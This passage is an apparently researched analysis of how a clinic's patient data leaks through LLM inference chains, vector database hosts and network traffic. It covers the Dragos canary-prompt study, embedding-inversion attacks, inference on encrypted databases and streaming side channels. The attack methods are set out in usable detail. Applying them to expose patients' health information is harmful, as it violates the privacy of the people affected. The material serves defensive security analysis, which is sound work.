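A prompt sent to a single address may pass through several companies, each of which would have to honour ZDR. The gateway OpenRouter, for example, forwards each request to one of many inference providers. Its users can add a setting to a request (`provider.zdr`) that restricts it to endpoints (a provider's entry points for particular models) that OpenRouter lists as ZDR. Another setting (`provider.data_collection`) can exclude providers that may store data, but it allows them by default. Users can also refuse training on their data in their account settings, but this does not exclude providers that store prompts without training on them.

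The final provider may forward the request again. In November, Novita, another host, told customers that a routing fault had sent some requests for models made by MiniMax, a Chinese company, to MiniMax's own API. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, Novita warned that third parties might have read or stored the contents. A customer who chose Novita to keep prompts away from MiniMax would have had no way to notice the rerouting.

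Resellers add another party that handles the customer's prompt. On an inference marketplace, the seller offering the lowest price gets the request. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, describes a grey market of "transfer stations" that sell access to well-known models far below the official price. Many of them run on a few open-source programs that receive the customer's prompt, swap in a real access key, and pass the prompt on to the official service. Reselling full-price access at a discount would lose money, so many operators use stolen keys. Unit 42 warns that operators may also monitor customers' sessions and mine them for sensitive data. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of State Security gave developers a similar warning in June. A clinic is unlikely to buy from such a seller knowingly,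 but its software supplier might.

A rough sum shows how a chain adds up. Suppose five companies can read the clinic's prompts: a gateway, a reseller, the host that runs the model, the firm that rents the host its servers, and a service that collects the host's error reports. Suppose also that each has a 3% chance of a breach in any one year, a figure chosen only for the illustration. If the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is

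1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 14%

Breaches are unlikely to be independent, because the companies run the same software, rent from the same suppliers and attract the same thieves. If a single shared cause, such as a flaw in software they all use, has a 1% chance of exposing all five in a year, and separate risks make up the rest of each company's 3%, the chance of at least one breach falls to about 10.6%. But the chance that all five suffer a breach in the same year rises from about one in 41 million to about one in 100.

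When all five companies hold a prompt in full, the shared cause is slightly better than separate causes would be, since a second theft of the same prompt adds little. It is worse for anyone who has divided their data between companies, as the clinic does by keeping its database host separate from its inference provider, and as cryptographic designs do when they rely on two servers not colluding.

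One breach can also lead to another, because thieves find credentials for other systems in the prompts they steal. The customer may not know how many companies to count, and a sixth with the same risk would raise the figure that assumes independent breaches to 16.7%.

### Two million planted secrets

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), published on 19 November 2026, reports an experiment to find who was reading prompts along these routes. From July to November, HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos, and his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained planted secrets, known as canaries. Some were web links, and others were working keys to accounts at the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS). The accounts were empty and logged every action. Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so if anyone used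 it, the team could identify the leaked prompt and the model, router and privacy setting it was sent with.

KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) describes how the Dragos team also mapped the routes its requests took. Each request included the address of an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own network address and the time. The team sent some requests that were slightly broken. Each router along the way wrapped the error it received in its own error message, so the layers showed the chain of routers. Of about 2,000 routes traced this way, several hundred included a system that Dragos could not identify. The owner of an unidentified system can read the prompt and has no contract with the customer, though the system isn't necessarily hostile.

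Moore found that thieves had broken into three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest break-in dated to mid-July. In the largest, Dragos sent one provider a couple of hundred AWS keys, each in a single request, during a few short windows in late October, and the thieves took every request it sent in those windows. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, adds that the same providers were handling real customers' requests at the time, and that Dragos believes the thieves almost certainly copied those too. The thieves tested some keys within hours, searched the accounts for more credentials and tried to create their own users, making tens of thousands of calls to AWS.

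Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Moore infers that the intruder was copying requests as they entered the provider's systems, perhaps on something like a load balancer, rather than taking them from a log deeper in those systems. The provider has not confirmed this, but it is hard to think of a better explanation. If Moore is right, the intruder had each prompt before the provider decided whether to store it, so no retention setting could have helped. At the other two providers, some of the stolen requests did carry the ZDR flag.

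Secrets sent to two of the three providers turned up almost immediately on the same rented server, so one intruder appears to have had access to both. A break-in at a supplier that both providers use could also explain this. In either case the two leaks were not independent, and a customer who had split work between those two providers for safety would have gained no protection.

Sellers on an open marketplace could read users' requests without breaking in. They listed models at the lowest price, switched on request logging and read the requests they received. Moore's team saw individuals on what looked like home internet connections opening the planted links. One of them, on a Mac in France, copied the passwords from two prompts and typed them in by hand to try to log in to a Dragos server as its administrator. The team also found that a router was passing some of its traffic to the marketplace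 without telling customers. The operator said it had stopped doing this.

The study's third finding concerns a Chinese AI lab that Moore did not name. Between July and October, the lab's systems fetched the planted links from more than half of the prompts the team sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked as ZDR or "no data collection". Sending the prompt through an American company that resold the lab's models made no difference. Twenty-four days after the team sent one of the prompts, somebody posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a workplace app, and within two minutes three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of that link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

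The evidence does not establish KBY Technologies' conclusion that the full prompt was stored, since a stored list of links would have been enough. It looks as though a security team received a complaint, searched its records for the eight characters and shared the match with colleagues. That would be more innocent than spying, but somebody must still have kept part of a prompt for more than three weeks.

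Large American companies also fetched links. One opened a planted link more than two months after the team had sent it in a single request to the company's search service. The delay means that the company had kept the link, whereas a search service may have good reason to open a link while it is answering a request.

### What the companies answered

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), published on 22 November, reports that the company removed three providers from its platform and withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints. Some of these endpoints were at providers that the researchers had flagged, but OpenRouter withdrew the status from others as a precaution, so the total doesn't measure how many endpoints violated ZDR. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named its three providers or said whether the two sets are the same. OpenRouter stated that the tests showed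 no breach of its own systems. It is adapting Moore's method to continue such checks and will require validation before it restores ZDR status to an endpoint. This change implies that the ZDR label had previously rested largely on what providers told OpenRouter.

MiniMax said on 24 November that its security monitoring system had extracted links from some requests, including ones marked for zero data retention (ZDR). The system stored the links in security logs and automatically opened some of them. According to MiniMax, the logs recorded only links and network addresses, and it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties. It said that it had deleted the stored links and switched the mechanism off on the forwarding routes it had confirmed.

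MiniMax is probably the unnamed lab. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Dragos identified MiniMax as the company that had exposed users' confidential data, including data from users who had opted out of storage. MiniMax's account also fits the behaviour that Moore described. OpenRouter had already emailed users to warn that third parties might have read what they sent to MiniMax's models, and 송 (2026) reported in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* that test links were accessed 40 to 130 hours after the requests. Automatic monitoring could explain the delay, since a system can store links and process them days later.

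Even if everything in MiniMax's notice is true, the company stored links from ZDR prompts and acted on them. The clinic's letters contain few links, so a system like this one would collect little from them, but a monitoring system could pick out names or patient numbers just as easily. A provider's security team may believe that its logs don't count as retention, which is a reason to ask for a contract that defines retention and mentions security logs in the definition.

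Three hosts, Together, Novita and Phala, published their own notices. Phala reported that an attacker had taken over an inference server and could read requests while the server was processing them. Phala had put the server into production without its full set of protections. Its notice covers requests to one DeepSeek model that came through OpenRouter between 21 October and 8 November, a little over 18 days. The samples stolen from Together included five decoy credentials planted by security researchers, so Together may well be one of Moore's three. Together has since made ZDR the default for new accounts.

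Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told customers who had used three of them to treat every secret in their prompts as exposed and to revoke it. This is good advice for passwords and keys, but the clinic can't revoke or replace a patient's medical history.

### Providers that set off no alarm

Moore's study offers strong evidence about the providers where it detected leaks, because there are few innocent explanations for a stranger obtaining a secret that existed in only one prompt. Fetched links are weaker evidence than login attempts, because safety software opens links automatically. The study provides much less evidence about the providers where it detected no leaks.

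A planted key reveals a reader only if the reader copies it, tries it and does so while somebody is watching the account. Let p be the chance, before any test, that a provider leaks prompts, and let s be the chance that a leak there would have set off an alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the provider leaks is

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

When p is 10%, a test that finds nothing lowers the chance to about 1% if its sensitivity s is 90%, and to about 5% if s is 50%. If s is 5%, the chance is still 9.5%, so the customer has learned almost nothing.

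The value of s depends on who is reading. A thief who wants cloud accounts will try the keys, so s is high and Moore's bait works well. An employee who reads medical letters out of curiosity has no use for an AWS key, and a company that quietly keeps prompts for training never needs to open a link, so for them s is close to zero. At an otherwise reputable provider, the clinic has most reason to worry about these honest-but-curious readers.

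Sampling lowers s as well. If a provider keeps only a fraction f of its traffic, the chance that it keeps at least one of n test prompts is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If it keeps one request in ten thousand, the chance for a thousand test prompts is 9.5%. Together's stolen samples came mostly from four days, so a researcher who sent no test prompts on those days would probably have found nothing.

For the same reason, the count of three breached providers is a minimum. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many providers the team tested and how heavily it tested each one.

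Customers can also plant canaries, as Dragos recommends. The clinic could write a letter about an invented patient, include a link that exists nowhere else, and ask the model about that patient every few days, since the inference provider receives a letter only when a question retrieves it. If the letter were also stored in the database, though, an alarm would not show which company had leaked it. The clinic would do better to use two links, one stored in the database with a patient nobody ever asks about and the other added by its application to prompts only. The embedding service should never receive the second link and would receive the first only once. An alarm would still go off only if a reader clicked a link.

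## What the database host can learn

Unlike the inference provider, the database host holds the whole collection from the first day, but what it can read depends on what the clinic uploads. The clinic currently uploads the text of its letters along with their embeddings. It could instead upload only the embeddings, or encrypted embeddings that can still be searched.

### Text beside embeddings

While the text is in the database, a host employee with access to the running server can read it with ordinary commands. One command can list every letter that mentions warfarin, and another can do the same for HIV or alcohol.

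The host can also infer questions from the text of the passages they retrieve, even though it receives the questions only as embeddings. If a doctor's question retrieves eight passages about patients who bled on warfarin, it is fairly obvious what the doctor asked. Encrypting the text before uploading it would remove this clue.

### Embeddings without the text

If the clinic keeps the text on its own server, or encrypts it with a key that the host cannot get, but uploads unencrypted embeddings, the simplest way for the host to read them is to guess the text. The embedding service gives every customer practically the same numbers for the same words, so anyone at the host can buy embeddings of likely questions and see which lie close to the clinic's. A million guesses of 15 tokens each would have cost $1.50 at the 2023 price for an OpenAI model reported in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As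 Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023).

Morris and colleagues wanted to recover texts that nobody had guessed. Their method, Vec2Text, is the best-known form of embedding inversion, the reconstruction of a text from its embedding. It works as follows:

1. The attacker embeds millions of public texts with the same embedding model that the victim used.
2. The attacker trains a language model on these pairs to write a text when given its embedding. The first guess usually has the right topic and the wrong details.
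3. The attacker embeds the guess and compares the result with the stolen embedding.
4. A second trained model receives both embeddings, the difference between them and the words of the guess, and writes a corrected text.
5. The attacker repeats steps 3 and 4 until the two embeddings match.

In one example, the original sentence was about Nabo Gass, a German painter born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had the right name but gave his birth as 11 August 1974 in Erlangen. The second had the right month and year, the third had everything except a comma, and the fourth was exact.

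Vec2Text's rate of exact recovery from embeddings falls steeply as passages get longer. With 50 rounds of correction and several candidate texts kept in each round, it recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly from the embeddings of GTR, an open model. From those of OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, it recovered 60.9% of web passages of about 32 tokens, but only 8% of passages of about 81 tokens. The longer reconstructions still shared most of their words with the originals, scoring 84 out of 100 for overlap. For biomedical texts of about 127 tokens, the score was about 60.

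Morris and colleagues also tested their attack on clinical notes from an American hospital, with fake names in place of the real ones. They cut each note to 32 tokens and embedded it with the GTR model. The attack recovered 26% of the notes exactly and 89% of the patients' full names. It did worst on specific medical terms such as "hypoxic".

The clinic's passages are 300 tokens long, longer than any that Morris and colleagues tested, so an attacker would probably recover the topic and some of the words but rarely a whole passage. The questions are much more exposed because they are short. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, retrained Vec2Text for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, whose embeddings have 1,536 numbers, as the clinic's do. The attack exactly recovered 47.4% of 800 health-related prompts, ignoring capitalization. Those prompts had 60 to 80 characters,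 and the warfarin question is shorter, at 52.

The prompts were questions that members of the public, not doctors, had asked chatbots, and many followed stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of…", which may have made them easier to recover. On the other hand, Elaasar and Lopes used only five rounds of correction and kept a single candidate. In the 2023 tests on ada-002, keeping several candidates raised exact recovery from about 15% to 61%, so an attacker who used more rounds and candidates would probably do better than 47%. Training took about 62 hours on five graphics processors, and the attack would then work against every customer who uses the same embedding model.

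### Attacks that need less

Training Vec2Text takes millions of queries to the embedding model. That requirement does little to protect the clinic, because anyone can buy access to the clinic's embedding model, but it might protect a customer whose model is private. More recent attacks have weakened that protection.

Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, train a text generator once, on embeddings from a model of their own. To attack another model, they need some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. They put the victim's embeddings in a matrix E_V and their own model's embeddings of the same texts in a matrix E_A, and find the matrix W that makes E_V·W as close as possible to E_A. The least-squares solution takes one step:

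W = (E_VᵀE_V)⁻¹ E_VᵀE_A

They then multiply any other stolen embedding by W and give the result to the generator. With 1,000 pairs, the reconstructions of 200 web texts scored about 41 out of 100 on Rouge-L, a measure of shared word sequences, for two OpenAI models. Vec2Text scored below 20 with the same number of pairs. Chen and colleagues stress that a single pair is enough for partial success, but reconstructions made with one pair scored 10, barely above the 7 for random embeddings.

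A host could easily have a thousand pairs. If the clinic stored its text unencrypted for a year before encrypting it, the host's old backups contain 80,000.

Other attacks don't need pairs of texts and embeddings collected in advance. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, search for a matching text by querying the embedding model, with no training specific to that model, and recover the key meaning rather than the exact words. Zero2Text, which *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes, uses a language model to propose sentences and gradually learns to translate between the embeddings of the attacker's model and the victim's. Both attacks still need to query the victim's embedding model.

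Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, present a method that needs neither pairs nor queries. It learns to translate embeddings from an unknown model into the space of a known one, relying on the fact that different models arrange meanings in similar ways. They trained it on a million embeddings from each model, about twelve times the clinic's collection, and tested it on 8,192 patient records. The true embedding nearest to a translated one belonged to the right record 100% of the time for one pair of models, 60% for another and 1% for the worst. Keeping the embedding model secret therefore offers some protection, but not reliably.

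### Adding noise

The clinic could add a random number to each of the 1,536 values in an embedding before uploading it. Morris and colleagues tested this with GTR, drawing the numbers from a bell curve with standard deviation λ. At λ = 0.001, search quality did not change and the reconstruction score fell by about 10%. At λ = 0.01, search quality fell by about 2% and the reconstruction score fell to 13% of its original value. GTR embeddings have 768 values, so the noise at λ = 0.01 has a length of about 0.01 × √768 ≈ 0.28, compared with 1 for the embedding itself.

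Noise may protect less than this result suggests, because Morris and colleagues trained their attack on embeddings without noise, and they warn that an attacker could train with it. Chen and colleagues tested several published defences against ALGEN and found none effective. Noise can blur names and dates, but it can't hide the topic without ruining the search. A search for bleeding on warfarin works only if the embeddings of letters about it are still close together after noise is added, and a host that can run the search can find the same letters.

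### Equality, order and distance

Conventional encryption destroys the distances that the search depends on. Some designs therefore use encryption that preserves one property of the data, and the host learns that property.

Many vector databases store a few ordinary columns beside each embedding, such as the patient's sex or the date of the letter, to narrow searches. Deterministic encryption always turns the same value into the same ciphertext, so the host can search for equal values without reading them, but it can also count them. If 85% of the rows in a column about smoking hold one ciphertext and 15% hold another, the host can use national statistics to guess which one means "smoker". Order-preserving encryption gives larger values larger ciphertexts, which allows searches for a range of ages. If every age from 0 to 100 occurs in the column, the host can work out all the ages by sorting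 the ciphertexts.

Naveed, Kamara and Wright (2015), in *Inference Attacks on Property-Preserving Encrypted Databases*, attacked encrypted records from the 200 largest hospitals in an American dataset, using public statistics from other hospital records. When the data was encrypted deterministically, they recovered the risk of dying, and whether the patient had died, for every patient in at least 99% of the hospitals. When it was encrypted with order-preserving encryption, they recovered age, length of stay and severity of disease for at least 80% of patients in at least 95% of the hospitals. The attacker had a copy of the encrypted database but saw no queries.

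Strong encryption of the sensitive columns may not help if the columns beside them leak information. In *The Tao of Inference in Privacy-Protected Databases*, Bindschaedler, Grubbs and colleagues (2018) inferred strongly encrypted diagnoses. When their method predicted that a patient had a mental-health or substance-abuse condition, it was right 97% of the time, though that figure doesn't show how many such patients the method missed.

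A secret rotation of the embeddings preserves the distances between them. In two dimensions, for example, a quarter turn moves (3, 1) to (−1, 3) and (1, 2) to (−2, 1), and the distance between the two points stays √5. The host can therefore rank passages correctly without knowing the original numbers, and search takes no more computation than before.

However, if the embeddings have 1,536 dimensions, a host with 1,536 independent pairs of original and rotated embeddings can calculate the rotation exactly, by solving the same least-squares problem as ALGEN. Without any pairs, the host in effect has the output of an unknown embedding model, which is the case Jha and colleagues attack. Even without undoing the rotation, the host can group letters by topic, and if it knows the contents of one letter, it can find similar ones. Multiplying all embeddings by a secret number adds no protection, as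 *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out, because an attacker can rescale every embedding to length 1.

### Result sizes and rows read

Some leaks occur no matter how the data is encrypted. ECRYPT-EU (2016), a European research network's cryptography blog, describes attacks on outsourced databases in which the attacker uses only how much data is returned or which records are read.

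The clinic is fairly safe from attacks on result sizes because every question returns eight passages, and padding hides the differences in their lengths. The risk returns if staff filter by a range, such as patients aged 70 to 80, because the number of matches then varies. According to an abstract in the archive of CPS-VO, a research network, reconstructing the counts for a column with N possible values takes on the order of N² log N randomly chosen range queries. For 125 possible ages, that is about 75,000 queries, ignoring constants, or 150 days of the clinic's questions if every one included such a filter.

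The identity of the rows reveals more. *Onyx* (Rathee, Watson and colleagues, 2026) reports that one published attack on encrypted keyword search recovered about 85% of queries after the attacker had learned about ten of them. Others achieved near-perfect recovery with only a public collection resembling the private one. An attacker who can add documents needs even less. Ten planted letters can distinguish 1,024 surnames. If the surnames are numbered from 0 to 1,023 and letter k contains every surname whose number has a 1 as its kth binary digit, the planted letters returned by a search for a surname identify its number. The clinic files letters from outside every day, so planting ten would not be hard.

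Most of these attacks target keyword search. Rathee and colleagues cite an attack on the kind of index that vector databases use. The pages read from disk were enough to infer which embeddings the search had fetched.

A stolen copy of a database can also contain this history. Several encrypted databases rest their security claims on the assumption that a snapshot adversary, who obtains such a copy, sees no queries. Grubbs, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017) argue in *Why Your Encrypted Database Is Not Secure* that this assumption doesn't hold for any real database system. Database servers keep transaction logs, caches and performance statistics, so a realistic snapshot contains traces of past queries. The clinic should therefore assume that a thief with one full copy of the running server has some of the information a persistent observer would have.

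### One patient's rows

Suppose the clinic has encrypted its text and rotated its embeddings, and an employee of the host wants to find a neighbour's letters. The employee can see which rows each question retrieves, but can't read them.

On an average day, 500 questions each retrieve eight of the database's 80,000 rows. If rows were retrieved at random, any given row would come up on about 4.9% of days. The employee knows from village gossip which days the neighbour visited the clinic. If the doctor's questions retrieved the same row at every visit, that row came up on all of those days. After three known visits, about nine other rows would also have come up every time by chance (80,000 × 0.049³). The expected number falls to 0.45 after four visits and 0.02 after five.

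Some rows come up nearly every day because real questions are not random. The employee can discard most of those by checking which rows also come up on days when the neighbour was elsewhere. If the doctor asks about other matters at some visits, the same rows would not come up every time, so the employee might need ten visits instead of five to find the match.

Once the employee has found the neighbour's row, they can trace requests for it as far back as the logs go. A burst of requests suggests an illness, and requests at three on a Sunday morning suggest an emergency. If the requests stop for good, the patient may have died or moved away. The other rows returned with it are also informative. If the employee is a patient too, takes warfarin and has identified the row for a letter about the drug, seeing the neighbour's row in the same results would suggest that the neighbour also takes warfarin.

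None of this is certain, because an insurer's enquiry or a new doctor reading old files would produce the same burst of requests. But the employee has learned something about a named person's health even though every letter in the database is encrypted.

### Hiding the rows

Three techniques can hide which rows a question needs, and all of them cost more than an ordinary search.

In a homomorphic search, the clinic encrypts the question's embedding in a way that allows arithmetic on the encrypted numbers. For a question (3, 1, 2) and a passage (1, 2, 3), the host computes an encryption of their similarity score, 3×1 + 1×2 + 2×3 = 11, without learning the question's numbers or the result. It returns the encrypted scores, and the clinic decrypts them and picks the best. The host has to compute a score for every passage it might return, and the ciphertexts are far larger than the numbers they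 encrypt. Many such systems hide only the question and assume that the host may read the documents, which suits a public search engine better than a clinic.

Private information retrieval fetches a record by its position without revealing the position. Stanford's *PIR 3* lecture slides use a four-by-four grid of records as an example. To get record 10, in the third row and second column, the client sends four encrypted numbers: 0, 1, 0 and 0. In each row, the host multiplies each record by the number for its column and adds the results, which gives an encryption of the record in the second column. It returns encryptions of records 2, 6, 10 and 14, and the client decrypts the third. The host processes every record in the same way. The clinic's 80,000 passages would fit in a 283-by-283 grid, and fetching one would return a column of 283 passages, or about 350 KB before encryption adds to the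 size. The clinic can also encrypt the passages beforehand, so that the host learns neither their text nor which one the clinic wanted.

Oblivious RAM hides which records the clinic reads by moving each record after every use. In Path ORAM, the common form, the host stores encrypted blocks in a tree of buckets, and the clinic keeps a private map that assigns each block to one path from the root to a leaf. Suppose letter 3 is on path 2. The clinic downloads all the buckets on path 2, takes out letter 3, assigns it to a new random path, say path 4, and writes the buckets back with fresh encryption. Letter 3 waits in the clinic's memory, or in a bucket that both paths share, until the clinic can move it further along path 4. When the clinic next needs letter 3, it reads path 4. The host sees a read of path 2 and a read of path 4, as it would if the clinic had wanted two different letters.

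*Compass* (Zhu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) made this practical for embeddings. The clinic's application would search the index itself, fetching a few blocks at a time and computing distances locally, while the host only stored the blocks. On 100,000 embeddings of 512 numbers each, a question took eight round trips, 19 MB of traffic and 0.8 seconds over a slow connection between regions. On 1.5 million passages from a health search engine, it took 14 round trips, about 380 MB and seven seconds. The host can still tell when the clinic asks a question, whether it is searching or adding a letter, and roughly how much data it stores.

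In *MESS*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) accept some leakage in exchange for speed. The clinic would turn each embedding into a string of bits, flip some of the bits at random and upload the strings. The host would search the noisy strings and return many encrypted candidates, which the clinic would decrypt and rank. The table gives their measurements for one question over a simulated slow connection, on a set they list as a million embeddings. An ordinary search transferred about 2 KB.

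| Method | What the host still sees | Traffic | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic search within clusters | Size of the collection, time of each question | 209 MB | 27 s |
| Compass (oblivious RAM) | Size, time, type of operation | 46 MB | 1.1 s |
| MESS (noisy bit strings) | The noisy strings and the rows they match | 1.3 MB | 0.6 s |

The figures for Compass here are higher than in its own paper, except on the health search set, where they are lower, so the exact ratios are somewhat uncertain.

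MESS's privacy guarantee limits how much more likely the host is to see a given string from one embedding than from another. If each bit flips with probability p, the limit is ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ, where d is the number of bits in which the two true strings differ. At p = 10%, a rate Cui and colleagues tested for questions, the limit for d = 10 is 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to one. Because the limit grows with d, the guarantee hides small differences, such as a changed date, but hardly the difference between a letter about warfarin and one about a broken wrist. Cui and colleagues accept that the host can infer meaning directly from the noisy strings.

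Onyx, by Rathee and colleagues, runs the search inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the host's own processor. It uses oblivious RAM only between that processor and the disk, which keeps the heavy traffic off the internet. On 20 million embeddings of 3 KB each, Onyx took about 12 milliseconds a question and handled about 70 questions a second with one virtual processor. Compass took about 160 milliseconds when run inside the same hardware. Onyx's guarantee assumes that nobody breaks the hardware's isolation, an assumption the server-side design of Compass doesn't need.

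Hiding the search is of little use if the application then fetches the eight encrypted texts by row number. Those fetches also have to use private information retrieval or oblivious RAM.

The clinic's collection is small enough that a simpler approach than private search would work. The clinic could keep the embeddings and text in its own server's memory, search them there, and use the host only for an encrypted backup. The host would then see only the backup's size and the times of updates. With private search, each question might move about 50 MB, because the clinic's embeddings are three times as long as those in the smaller Compass test. Ten questions would then move about as much data as the clinic's entire 492 MB set of embeddings. Keeping the data on the clinic's own server would make that server more attractive to thieves, though it already handles every question and answer in plaintext.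 Private search makes more sense for collections that are too large to keep in-house or are shared by many offices.

### Omitted and altered passages

A malicious host can also change what the doctor reads. It could leave out the letter about a gastric bleed, or edit it to say that the patient tolerated warfarin well.

Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that a false passage planted by an outsider must be close enough to the question for the search to find it, and must then mislead the model once it is in the prompt. The host can skip the first requirement by returning any row it likes. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) describes attackers who tamper with the embedding model so that planted records push relevant ones out of the results. The host can keep a relevant record out of the results by deleting it.

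Authenticated encryption lets the clinic detect the edits by attaching to each ciphertext a short code that only someone with the key can compute. If the code also covers the row number, the host can't pass off one letter as another. But the host can still return an old version of a letter, from before the doctor added the bleed, because that version's code is still valid.

A Merkle tree lets the clinic detect both altered and outdated letters. It uses hashes, short fingerprints that change if any byte of the input changes. With four letters, the clinic hashes each one, then hashes the first two fingerprints together and the last two together. It hashes those two results into a single root, which it keeps. When the clinic fetches letter 3, the host must also send the fingerprint of letter 4 and the combined fingerprint of letters 1 and 2. The clinic then recomputes the root and checks it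 against the one it kept. For 80,000 passages, the host would send 17 fingerprints of 32 bytes, or 544 bytes in total.

Neither method shows that the eight passages were the closest matches. A host that runs the search can return eight letters that are genuine and current but irrelevant. In Compass, the clinic's application runs the search and checks every block it fetches against a Merkle root, so Zhu and colleagues can prove that the host cannot change the results without being detected.

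A clinic that leaves the search to the host could keep a copy of its embeddings and repeat some searches itself. If it checked a random 1% of its questions, a host that tampered with ten questions a day would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of going undetected for a month. A host that omitted one letter from the results for a single question would have a 99% chance. Spot checks would therefore deter a host that cheats routinely to save computing costs, but would do little to protect a particular patient. At the clinic's size, checking every question would be just as easy.

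None of these designs stops the host from deleting the data or refusing to answer. Zhu and colleagues exclude this from their threat model, reasoning that a host wants to keep its customers. That argument doesn't apply to an intruder who has taken over the host and wants a ransom, so the clinic needs a second copy somewhere else.

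## What outside attackers can reach

What outside attackers can learn depends on where they stand. They may watch the network, use the same provider as a fellow customer, come across a server that its owner forgot to lock, or reach the letters through the clinic's own application. (Thieves who copy prompts from inside a provider count as insiders.)

### Packet sizes and timing

A network observer might be an internet provider, a government agency or somebody on the same Wi-Fi. TLS hides the words from them but not the length of each message. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the rule for modern TLS encryption:

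size of ciphertext = size of plaintext + C

where C is a small constant. If an answer travelled in one piece, the observer would learn a single number. Most chat services stream their answers instead, sending each token as soon as the model has chosen it, and the observer then learns the length of every token.

Suppose the answer includes the words "stopped warfarin after a bleed", and the model splits them into seven tokens of 8, 4, 3, 2, 6, 2 and 6 characters, counting spaces. If C is 100 bytes, the observer records messages of 108, 104, 103, 102, 106, 102 and 106 bytes and subtracts 100 from each to get the token lengths. Many phrases fit those lengths, but a language model trained to do this can often pick a likely one, as Weiss and colleagues showed in 2024. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), they reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%.

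McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tried to infer only the topic of a conversation, which an observer can often do even when a provider sends tokens in groups. They took 100 phrasings of one question, whether money laundering is legal, and sent each to 28 models 100 times. They mixed this traffic with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora and trained classifiers on the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted messages. Their score combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic) with recall (the share of conversations on the topic that get flagged). It exceeded 98% for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71%, for one of Amazon's models, and guessing would have scored about 50%.

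The researchers also projected what would happen if an observer saw 10,000 ordinary conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 models, the projected precision was 100% while the classifier caught between 5% and 20% of the target conversations. The evidence for the 100% figure is thin. For three OpenAI models, projected precision drops from 100% to 10.5% once the classifier has to catch half of the target conversations. A single false alarm among about 2,340 test conversations would produce that drop, since one in 2,340 is 4.3 in 10,000 and 0.5 / (0.5 + 4.3) ≈ 10.5%. Finding no false alarms in a test of that size is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of one in 780. At that rate, about 98% of the flags would be wrong when the classifier catches a fifth of its targets. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the same work, warns that the precision figures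 are projections limited by the data.

An observer of the clinic has an easier task than an observer of a whole country because the topics of interest are more common there. Suppose a classifier catches 20% of the conversations about a topic and wrongly flags 1% of the others. About 0.2% of its flags are right if one conversation in 10,000 is about the topic, compared with 51% if one in 20 is. However, telling one medical question from another is presumably harder than telling a question about money laundering from one about rainbows.

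In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested an attack on medical and legal applications. The attacker first uses the target application as an ordinary customer and collects conversations paired with recordings of their traffic. Given a victim's recording, the attacker identifies the topic, finds the most similar recordings in the collection, and has a language model write text that fits both the examples and the observed lengths. A second model guesses the question from the answer, and the attacker repeats the process to refine both. On medical data, they report recovering about 65% of the content of the answers and 80% of the questions. They count a reconstruction as successful at 50% similarity in meaning, which a text about the right illness but the wrong patient could probably reach. The attacker also needs access to the same application, which outsiders would have if the clinic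 opened its assistant to patients.

### The fixes for streaming

OpenAI now adds a field of random text, of random length, to each streamed message, and Microsoft copied the idea for its own cloud. Mistral added a similar field, and xAI has also deployed protections. McDonald and Bar Or measured what such fixes achieve:

| Fix | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | A little more traffic |
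| Sending tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
| Injecting fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

The fixes worked less well on the tested versions of GPT-4o mini than on most other models. Grouping worked much better on most of the others.

The fixes look weak in the table, but Microsoft considers its padded service no longer at practical risk. Both can be true because the table's scores come from a test in which nearly half of the conversations were about money laundering. GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud scored 90.1% on that test, but its projected precision was about 1% when other conversations outnumbered those on the topic 10,000 to 1. A score of 92.9% may therefore be useless for finding a rare topic in a nation's traffic but still be of some use against a clinic, where the topic may be more common.

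Padding is also far from universal. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues examined seven common ways to build an application on a language model and found full defences in only one. They attribute this to intermediary software, since a small developer usually can't change its supplier's streaming format.

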